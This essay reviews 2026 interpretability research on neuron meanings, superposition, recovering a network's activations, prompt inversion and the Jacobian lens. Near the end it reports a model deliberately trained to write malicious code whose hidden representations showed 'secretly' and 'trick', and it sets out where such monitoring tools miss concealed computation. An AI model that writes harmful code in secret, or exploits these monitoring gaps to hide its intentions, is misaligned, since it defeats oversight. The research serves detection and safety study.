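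However, this layer has 1,024 neurons and the model sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, so there is roughly one neuron available per category. A language model layer has too few neurons to have one for each concept it represents. The explanation also concerns InceptionV1's late layers, whereas *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into cleaner parts. That supports superposition, but not decisively, because an SAE can also split a single concept into several dictionary entries.

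### How the audits judged neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI study, used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It scored each description by how well the activations predicted from it correlated with the neuron's actual activations, a method Cunningham and colleagues later applied to dictionary entries. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. The test included passages chosen because they activated the neuron strongly, which made high scores easier to get. On random passages alone, 0.2% of neurons passed.

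Cammarata has now examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model with the help of current AI tools, and judges that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but another judge's figure could differ by much more.

| Audit | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A written description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
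| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90%; another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |
| InceptionV1 with a corrected architecture, 2026 | Neurons in the last layer | Easy to interpret | 99 to 100% |

Cammarata describes his audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B as preliminary. He reports similar results for models with up to a trillion or more weights, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

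A neuron's poles are the positive and negative ends of its activation range. Neurons in many current language models can reach both poles because each multiplies two numbers, called the gate and the up value. Both are weighted sums of the input, but the gate first passes through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. With a gate of 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate of −3, both up values give activations within 0.3 of zero. The network then multiplies the activation by the neuron's fixed output direction, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore pushes the stream along −w, which can have a different meaning from w.

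Counting a neuron's positive and negative ends, or poles, separately makes a high percentage easier to reach. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to winter and its negative pole to tax law. These count as two clean results, even though the neuron has two meanings. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons.

The 2023 criterion was also stricter because it penalised weak activity with no obvious pattern, which has little to do with mixed meanings. Suppose a neuron responds strongly and recognisably to dates, but these responses account for only 40% of the variance in its activity, and the rest is weak activity of this kind. Even a perfect description of the strong responses would have a correlation of only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with the neuron's activity. The neuron would fail the 2023 test,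 but an auditor looking for one main meaning would probably pass it.

For these reasons, 1.7%, 70% and 90% do not form a single trend. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same warning in his newsletter, thezvi. The rise from 1.7% to 70% can't mean that networks have become more readable, because both audits used the same network. It comes partly from better labelling tools and partly from an easier criterion, in unknown proportions. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by applying the 2023 test to labels from today's tools.

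### From what activates a neuron to what it contributes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, on 10 November. They set out to ask what a neuron does in a computation instead of how many things activate it. They trace the small circuits a neuron takes part in and group similar circuits into "modes". A neuron may have a single mode, one main mode, or several. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado".

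Tigges and colleagues also test whether a description lets a judge detect when the neuron is active, identify the mode, predict how strongly it activates, and write new text that activates it. A clever label is less likely to pass these tests than to impress an auditor. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Weak activity can still matter, though. They restored a model's reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the up value are both below zero and their product is a small positive number.

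Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached compatible conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which focuses on what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, which connects these seemingly unrelated subjects. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate opens only when the activation is negative, so it promotes "John" through −w.

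Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The 1% finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions without ever contributing two at once.

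Support for neurons had also come before the essay. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE features are. If researchers need no more neurons than features to explain a behaviour, translating neurons into features gains them little and introduces errors. However, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. It uses a system of cooperating AI agents to describe neurons, because a single attempt often misses some of a neuron's concepts.

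Both camps could be partly right if superposition occurs in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but hardly at all in the neurons, because the stream needs much more compression. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons across 48 layers write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also notes that a method of splitting a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

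With this arrangement, people could read the neurons one by one, but would still need other methods for the residual stream between them and for the attention heads, which the neuron audits don't cover.

### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doubts it changes the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata advises treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. A critic can reply that this makes the claim true partly by definition. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains well how the neuron developed, but anyone using it to detect the letters "iy" would still get false alarms.

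Nanda also objects that even if every label were right, neurons could mean something in combination that their separate labels don't show. As Hindustan Times explains it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, about 1.6 million in all, which form more than a trillion pairs. The 2 to 4% of poles (two per neuron) that nobody understands would number 65,000 to 130,000. So people could read most of the neurons and still have no guarantee about the model. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

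Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This doesn't contradict the 90%, which refers to neuron labels rather than the model's workings. Hilton's centre wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, and a complete list of neuron labels would be only a beginning for that. His figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, because there is no agreed unit for "workings".

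Christopher Potts of Stanford University, in the same article, calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fairer in October, before the companion paper and Shone and Dunlap's experiments appeared. The second seems too strong if neurons can replace dictionaries for some purposes, because an account based on neurons has no reconstruction error.

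In a post that thezvi quotes, Evžen Wybitul writes that OpenAI employees outside interpretability were excited about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were saying it was fine. A good next step would be Gao's test, which runs the model on activations generated from the explanations. This is harder than predicting one neuron at a time, because errors in the 1.6 million predicted activations could build up from layer to layer.

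Some of the enthusiasm also came from people with a possible interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it isn't evidence against the findings.

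### Does understanding compound?

Cammarata responds to worries about scale by arguing that the work gets easier as it proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every solved entry supplies letters for the entries that cross it. Once researchers know what feeds into a neuron and what it feeds into, few explanations will fit. He says larger models also help, because their neurons are more specialised and so easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the most interesting part. Searching for "deception" among thousands of unknown neurons would give a vague result, but researchers with a complete map could identify the smaller parts that make up deceptive behaviour.

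The crossword comparison implies that clear neurons make their neighbours easier to work out. Suppose a computation uses 20 neuron poles and each has a 90% chance of being clear. If these chances are independent, all 20 will be clear only 12% of the time. If the clear ones help with the rest, the figure could be much higher. But wrong labels would also spread, as a wrong answer in a crossword spoils the entries that cross it. Researchers could test the comparison by hiding the labels of some well-understood neurons, inferring them from the neighbours' labels and the weights between them, and checking whether accuracy rises as more of the map is filled in. Cammarata suggests that filling in the map this way might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls the idea highly speculative.

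### Telling the two accounts apart

Finding a neuron with several meanings doesn't establish superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with the example of a one-neuron network. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives another case, in which features are perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons. Two neurons could store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. Training a larger network and checking whether its neurons are narrower wouldn't help much either, since both accounts predict that they will be.

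A neuron's history is more informative, and researchers can trace it by comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training, which are publicly available for the Pythia models. If Cammarata is right, a neuron should acquire one meaning first and then others close to it, as with "iy" and "diy". Under superposition, the new meaning could be unrelated to the old one, as long as the two rarely occur together.

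Retraining the network from different random weights would also help. Under superposition, a network could pack its features in many almost equally good ways, so the meanings that share a neuron should mostly change from one training run to the next. Related meanings should share a neuron again more often than chance. Researchers could also silence the neuron in each of its contexts. If "diy" and "do it yourself" play related roles in the network, silencing the neuron should disturb the same later neurons and similar predictions in both contexts.

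All these experiments need a way to decide whether two meanings are related that doesn't depend on the judge's ingenuity. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline for their neurons. Another control would be to build decoys by mixing the top examples of two unrelated neurons, then have the same auditors judge both decoys and real poles without knowing which are which. Suppose the auditors pass every clean pole and pass mixed poles as often as decoys. If they pass 90% of the real poles and 60% of the decoys, only 75% of the real poles are clean. If they pass only 10% of the decoys, about 89% are clean.

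## Can internal state be recovered after a network has discarded it?

Dictionaries, circuits and neuron labels all describe captured activations. In ordinary use, a network overwrites most of its activations almost as soon as it computes them. Anyone who later wants to explain a particular answer must first recover them.

Recovering a discarded internal state is hard whenever a step turns different inputs into the same output. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns both −3 and −5 into 0. Someone who has only the 0 can't tell which number produced it. To find out, they need a record made before the step, another path that preserved the information, or a way to run the computation again.

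A second route can be as simple as another neuron that receives the same input with its sign reversed. That neuron outputs 3 for −3 and 5 for −5, so the two neurons together lose no information. Knowing the possible inputs also helps. If the input was either −3 or 7, an output of 0 means it was −3.

### What a transformer keeps

Because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream, the software needs only the latest total. It normally overwrites the earlier totals, the neurons' activations and the attention patterns. The earlier totals can't be determined from the latest one alone, just as a sum of 8 could have come from 5 + 3 or from 6 + 2.

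Some intermediate results survive in the key-value cache. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. Attention heads use the keys to determine how much a later token should draw on an earlier one, and they copy the values. Processing each new token requires the earlier keys and values, so the software stores them.

The key-value cache holds only part of the network's state and contains no neuron activations. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 KB per token, whereas storing the residual stream at every layer would take 256 KB. Each layer's stream has 4,096 numbers per token, but the cache keeps only 2,048 for that layer, so one layer's keys and values aren't enough to determine the stream they came from.

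Deleting the cache loses no information as long as the text and the weights remain, though recomputing it takes time. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream. They had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion weights, generate 30 tokens with and without a cache, and the text was identical. When they copied the residual vectors from a run on one task into a run on another, the second run's output probabilities exactly matched the first's. This worked at every layer, so the residual vectors of all the tokens at any one layer determine everything the model does from there on.

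Qasim and colleagues use this to save memory. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, they store one 5 KB vector per token instead of 136 KB of keys and values. Li and colleagues describe this as storing the input to the bottom layer and rerunning the layers above it. That input comes from looking the token up in a table, so storing the token's number, which fits in four bytes, would work equally well.

### Running the model again

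To rebuild the activations behind an answer, researchers need the exact weights, the model's full input, and the tokens it produced. The software usually picks each token partly at random, but researchers who have the finished text don't need to repeat those picks. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so a single pass over the input and output rebuilds them all.

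Someone outside the company running a model may not see all the text needed to recover its activations. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* that someone who sees every token can determine the state of a standard transformer. This guarantee fails if the user can't see the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, because different hidden prompts can lead to the same reply through different activations. It can also fail if the model feeds a vector into its next step instead of a token. The company could still rebuild the activations in either case, but in the second it would have to save or recompute the vectors as well as the text.

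Even with everything saved, a rerun may not match the original exactly, because computers round their sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

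The order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can therefore produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch, even if the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results differed across these combinations with the common 16-bit formats, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

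Li and colleagues rebuilt keys and values bit for bit in 12 models from six families, but they had to match the original weights, numerical precision, software routines, token positions and batching. Processing the same text in different chunks shifted the scores of possible next tokens by up to 1.25, enough to multiply one token's odds against another by about 3.5. Exact replay is therefore difficult for a commercial service, which generates tokens one at a time in batches that keep changing.

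For interpretation, an approximate rerun is usually good enough. If researchers feed in the saved tokens instead of generating new ones, rounding errors can't change the text. Most activations should then be close to the originals, although a dictionary feature near its threshold might be active in one run but not the other.

The alternative is to record activations as the model runs. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, recording the residual stream at every layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. The table compares this with smaller records.

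| What to save | Per token | Per million tokens | What a rerun must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 bytes | 4 MB | Everything |
| Residual stream at every eighth layer | 164 KB | 164 GB | Up to seven layers to reach a missing one |
| Residual stream at every layer | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB | Neurons and attention patterns within each layer |

Neuron activations would take even more space. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, would need another 3.3 MB per token. It makes sense to save the text of every conversation and record activations only when an exact match matters. Li and colleagues also show that a rerun need not repeat much work. Rebuilding each layer of a 24-layer model separately from the bottom takes 276 layer runs, but rebuilding them all in a single sweep takes 23.

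### From activations back to the prompt

Someone might instead have the activations but not the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never end in the same state, even though many parts of a transformer are many-to-one. The theorem covers transformers that have smooth components, start from random weights and train for any finite number of ordinary gradient steps. With probability one, such a transformer is injective, meaning that every prompt up to the maximum length gives a different final vector at its last token.

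Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w for prompt A and w<sup>2</sup> for prompt B. The outputs are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a randomly chosen w will almost certainly be neither. In a real model, the weights that give two particular prompts the same output likewise form a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper, unless the outputs are equal for all weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that exception by constructing weights that give the two prompts different outputs. There are finitely many prompts, so the sets for all pairs together still have no volume. Training bends and stretches the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without.

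The theorem holds for almost all weights, but there are exceptions. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, swapping them changes nothing that the model computes. The theorem also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. Llama-3.1-8B's final vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and specifying each token of a prompt takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, though.

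Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs, and found none in six models. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added every possible next token to each. That produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Some of the closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only by blank lines at the end.

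Storing the weights in 4 bits produced no collisions either, but rounding the activations can produce them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a few with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. The prompts that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as the text got longer. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, but all 18 modern models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth functions.

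### An algorithm that reads the prompt

Even if only one prompt matches the activations, testing every possible prompt would take too long. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm avoids this search by using the activations at every position of one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. In the worst case, this takes 20 × 50,000, or a million, attempts. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer.

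On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations in an average of 28 seconds, while trying tokens at random took more than an hour. It also recovered all 50 test prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying less than 0.25% of the vocabulary at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested the released code on another 100 prompts for GPT-2 and also recovered every one correctly. Their own slower method, which commits to a token only after adjusting a free vector to fit the activations, recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of its mistakes were on common short words. The fitting error jumped as soon as the method chose a wrong token, so failures could be detected without the original prompt.

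All these tests used the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are invertible only over restricted inputs, such as real sequences of tokens, and not over arbitrary ones.

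Someone who has the weights can therefore recover the prompt from a saved layer and use it to rebuild every other layer. But the model hasn't necessarily computed everything that can be inferred from the prompt. If a prompt contains the number 8,191, a reader can identify the number from the activations and calculate that it is prime, even if the model never did. Nikolaou and colleagues rightly argue that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the cause can't be missing information. However, the information may be in a form that no later layer can use.

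The algorithm can't recover a model's activations from its reply. Choosing a token reduces thousands of numbers to a single word, so a vast number of different states can produce the same word. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The models completed it with "dog" every time, but all the final vectors were different. Someone who sees only "dog" can't tell which of the 10,000 states produced it. With the full prompt, they could recompute the state by running the model.

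### Erasure in the residual stream

A layer can also remove something that an earlier layer wrote. If an attention head in layer 1 adds (2, 0) to the residual stream and a head in layer 3 adds (−2, 1), the total is (0, 1), the same as if layer 1 had written nothing and layer 3 had added (0, 1). Erasure could be useful to a model because the stream has limited room, and removing an old result makes space for a new one.

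*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports that some attention heads in a four-layer language model consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. This can mislead researchers who credit each head with its direct effect on the output. If one head raises a token's score by 2 and another erases that contribution, both look important, although together they contribute nothing. The finding comes from one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is in large ones.

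The injectivity theorem implies that some trace of the prompt survives in the final vector, but an intermediate result can still disappear from it completely. The key-value cache may hold a trace of that result, because the keys and values at layer 2 are computed from the residual stream before layer 3 changes it. A full rerun of the network recovers whatever the cache doesn't hold.

### Has a model that chooses silently chosen anything?

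In *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) describe a thought experiment in which a user tells a chatbot to pick rock, paper, or scissors without saying which. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. Jahrens and Martinetz argue that the chatbot had not chosen anything until it answered that question. Their case rests mainly on theory rather than measurements.

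Their argument is that the text fully determines the activations. Once you know the text, knowing the activations as well tells you nothing more about the next token:

I(state; next token | text) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the model gives rock a probability of 40%, paper 35% and scissors 25%, it gives those same probabilities in every conversation with the same wording. The software then picks one at random when the assistant answers. Jahrens and Martinetz illustrate this by generating several continuations of a conversation from just before the assistant states its decision. The continuations contain different choices, although the assistant had already claimed to have decided.

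The key-value cache complicates this conclusion but doesn't change it. The model might have computed a strong preference for rock when it wrote that it had chosen. The cache could store that preference, and attention heads could read it when the user asks. However, the same text would always produce the same preference. Jahrens and Martinetz don't count this as a thought, because they require a thought to be hidden information that the visible text doesn't determine. They compare fixed preferences to reflexes and personal bias.

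This definition seems too narrow for interpretability. If a model gives "rock" a probability of 98%, it has settled on "rock" in a sense that researchers can study. They can rerun the text, find where the preference arises and try to change it. The definition would also exclude the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in advance if the text alone determines them, even though they are internal states with real effects.

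Jahrens and Martinetz also expect the probabilities to stay spread out, because language models learn to imitate all the people who could have written a text, some of whom would have chosen paper. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but less convincing for a chatbot further trained to give good answers, since that training doesn't reward matching a population of writers. Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities could check this for a particular conversation by reading the probabilities of the three choices.

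Jahrens and Martinetz argue that a choice determined from the start by a fixed random seed, which makes the software's random picks repeatable, would be too fragile to count. Changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" might produce a different answer with the same seed. They suggest giving the model a random vector at the start of each conversation and training it to make consistent choices from that vector. To rebuild such a model's activations, researchers would need to save the vector too.

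A model can also commit to a choice by writing "rock" in reasoning that the user doesn't see. The choice is then a token, which a rerun can recover if the company kept the reasoning. If the software removes the reasoning before the user's next message, the model loses access to its choice, and if nobody saved a copy, no one else can recover it either.

### Text as the carrier of state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes tokens as the only thing that carries information from one step of a language model to the next. It compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, just as the model reads the text so far, adds a token and starts again.

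This is correct about information. Levy and colleagues acknowledge the cache and say it adds nothing the model wouldn't recompute from the tokens. But the whiteboard comparison is slightly misleading, because a person whose memory had been reset might think something different the next time. A transformer would recompute the same intermediate results for each earlier token, apart from rounding, and later tokens can use those results even if they never appear in the text. The cache stores these results, so a researcher could change the next token by editing the cache without changing the text.

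When the model writes a result as a token, the result enters at the bottom layer and can pass through all the layers again. The cache can't do this, because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. If the model computes something at layer 60, later tokens can use it only at layer 61 and above. Jahrens and Martinetz note that this limits how many consecutive steps of thought the model can take without writing them out.

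A saved text can be enough to rerun a network's computation even if it doesn't describe that computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where a formula gives each number from the earlier ones. A program that has written the first five can compute the sixth, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still compute 42 as the next number. Researchers can recover the activations from the saved text, but they still have to interpret them.

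### Why nobody can rerun a brain

No equivalent of this procedure exists for brains. To replay an afternoon of someone's brain activity, a scientist would need the state of every neuron and synapse at noon, the chemicals around them, and every signal the brain then received from the senses and the rest of the body. By evening, the brain's activity will have changed those synapses. Chance also affects whether a synapse releases its chemical when a spike arrives, so even a perfect copy with the same inputs could behave differently.

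Recording everything in advance isn't possible either. Storing one bit per millisecond for each of 86 billion neurons, to show whether it fired, would take about 11 terabytes per second without compression. The larger problem is that no method can record so many neurons at once. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, even large recordings of freely moving animals remain limited, and tracking neuromodulators is harder still.

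A network's discarded internal state can't be recovered from its behaviour alone. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a diary as a low-bandwidth output that contains far too little information to specify the state of the brain that wrote it. A chatbot's transcript may be just as short, but anyone who also has the weights and the full input can run the chatbot again to recompute its internal state.

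### Memory in preserved tissue

Neural activity during learning can strengthen, weaken, or create synapses, and these changes can outlast the activity by years. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) tested whether a learned skill depends on such changes. They labelled synaptic contacts that had recently grown in the motor cortex of mice learning a task, then used light to shrink them. The mice lost much of the skill, but shrinking contacts that had grown during a different task did not have this effect. The skill therefore depended on the labelled synapses, although nobody could have worked out what the skill was by examining them.

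Lasting changes don't preserve the activity that caused them. A synapse that has become stronger by one unit might have gained one, or gained two and lost one. Other traces, such as the molecular changes that follow a new taste, fade within hours. At best, a preserved brain might reveal what a person had learned, but not the sequence of spikes that occurred while they were learning it.

In 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses. Respondents did not agree on which physical details matter most. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could, in principle, extract long-term memories from a static snapshot of brain structure.

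This is far from consensus in either direction, and it measures opinion about something nobody has done. A connectome would probably not be enough, because it leaves out much of what determines how a synapse behaves. A researcher with a preserved brain would be roughly in the position of someone who has a language model's weights but no record of its conversations. The researcher would also have to infer many of the synaptic strengths from the tissue, and couldn't question the brain to see what it knows.

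## Can computation that never shows in the output be detected?

Researchers may overlook a computation whose result never reaches the text, even after recomputing every activation behind a model's answer. Their two most common tests are ablation (disabling part of the model and checking whether the output changes) and probing (training a small classifier on the activations). Ablation can miss such a computation, while probing can indicate one that the model never performed.

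### Two errors in one small network

A network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons is enough to show both errors. One neuron computes a + b and the other computes a − b. The output is 1 times the sum plus 0 times the difference. If a is 5 and b is 3, the neurons hold 8 and 2, and the output is 8.

The output stays at 8 whether the second neuron is set to zero or to 1,000, so ablation alone would not reveal that the network subtracts. A probe trained to predict the difference would read it from the second neuron without error, but relying only on the probe could lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the network uses the difference to produce its answer.

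A probe can even recover a value that no neuron holds. Adding twice the second activation to the first gives 3a − b, or 12, so a probe can predict this quantity perfectly although the network never calculates it. Probes also miss some information in the activations, because most compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of two neurons' activations can show whether exactly one of the neurons is on.

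In a network this small, you can see that the neuron doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. In a transformer, many later components read the same residual stream, and a value that has no effect in one text may matter in another. Suppose a switch replaces the zero weight and turns on only in texts where the difference is needed. Ablating the neuron on any other text would still leave the output unchanged. Conditional computations like this are probably much more common than permanently useless ones, because training can't refine what a neuron computes while its output weight is zero. During that time, changing the neuron's input weights can't improve the network's predictions.

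### Rhymes that never reach the page

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began writing the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they suppressed "rabbit" and added "green", it ended in "green". In ordinary use, the text would have shown no trace of "habit".

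*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested the same idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the plan was shaping the line before the rhyme appeared.

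### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for representations that could affect what a model says in some context, even if they have no effect in the present one. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

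J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

In this formula, h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, rescale the result, and apply the model's usual calculation for turning a final state into token scores. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J<sub>ℓ</sub> and treats layer ℓ as if it were the last.

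Averaging lets the lens detect conditional computations. If the switch in the small network is on in one context out of ten, the average derivative for the difference neuron is 0.1, so the lens can detect the neuron even while the switch is off. If the output weight is always zero, the average is also zero and the lens misses the neuron. It would also miss a value that raises the output in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half.

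The lens can reveal reasoning steps that don't appear in the output. When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the effect did not come from some "8" already contained in the "spider" direction.

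Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be built from a few lens directions at a time, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, they found a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split each direction into a J-space component and a remainder.

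| Directions swapped | New item among the top five outputs when the model names its choice | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's direction inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held constant | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the naming task and at least 85% in the two-step questions. A probe could easily have identified a concept from it, but the remainder had much less effect on the answers, and most of that effect passed through the J-space.

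The lens can also pick up information that the model isn't using. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. After the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must have used another representation of the language to continue the text, one that the swap did not change.

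The lens missed some computations altogether. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters. But no numbers appeared in the lens when the model did this during ordinary writing, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the prompt asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

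A model's unspoken judgements matter most for monitoring it. Sonnet 4.5 had words such as "fake" and "injection" in its J-space when it was given fabricated search results, and a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code had "secretly" and "trick". These cases show that the lens can expose intentions that don't appear in the output, but not how often it would miss one, because the researchers already knew what was wrong with these models and inputs. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

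### Disagreements about the lens

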